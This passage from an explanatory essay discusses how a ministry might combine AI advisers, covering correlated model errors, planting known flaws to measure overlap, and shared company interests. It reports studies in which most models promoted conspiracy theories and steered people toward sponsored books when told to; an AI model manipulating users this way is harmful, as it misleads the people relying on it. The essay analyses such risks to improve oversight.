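0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9.

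| Correlation (*ρ*) | Flaws that both advisers miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

One adviser misses 100 flaws in 1,000. Adding a second adviser with the same miss rate cuts this to 10 if the two advisers' mistakes are independent, but only to 55 if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

AI models from different companies seem to share many mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated mistakes even when different companies had built them. This is worrying because a government would want the most accurate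 advisers it could get. Better models have since replaced the ones they tested, and these figures can't be converted directly into *ρ* for advice on drugs.

Different companies' models can also behave very differently. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, three complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% and usually argued against the theory instead. However, a model that usually refuses to promote conspiracy theories may still promote products when told to. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models in the book experiment, where Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how well the models steered people towards sponsored books.

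Advisers with the same owner sometimes disagree. The mathematician who wrote the Information Age article asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the company's high-profile new results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". The model may have been wrong, but people can get a disagreement like this with almost no effort and use it to decide where to look for errors.

A ministry could measure how much its advisers' mistakes overlap by planting known flaws in old reports and recording which ones each adviser misses. It might then do better to hire a slightly less accurate second adviser that makes different mistakes. If two advisers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 55 flaws in 1,000 get past both. If the second adviser instead misses 15%, but its misses are unrelated to the first one's, only 15 in 1,000 do.

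Different AI companies may still share an interest. They might all gain from a rule that lets ministries approve AI-designed drugs faster, so advisers from five companies could all recommend it. A ministry would then need advice from people who don't sell AI, such as university researchers, patients' groups and its own staff. Sceptics could discard Insilico's own ageing clock only because universities had built others, and that work needed funding.

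The order in which the ministry asks for advice matters too. If the second adviser starts from the first one's report, it will probably check the sums for sale and for a ban, and may never consider other options. The ministry could instead ask each adviser and the public to suggest plans before anyone sees the company's list. In the panel's case, it would have been enough for one person to propose a licence for people over 60.
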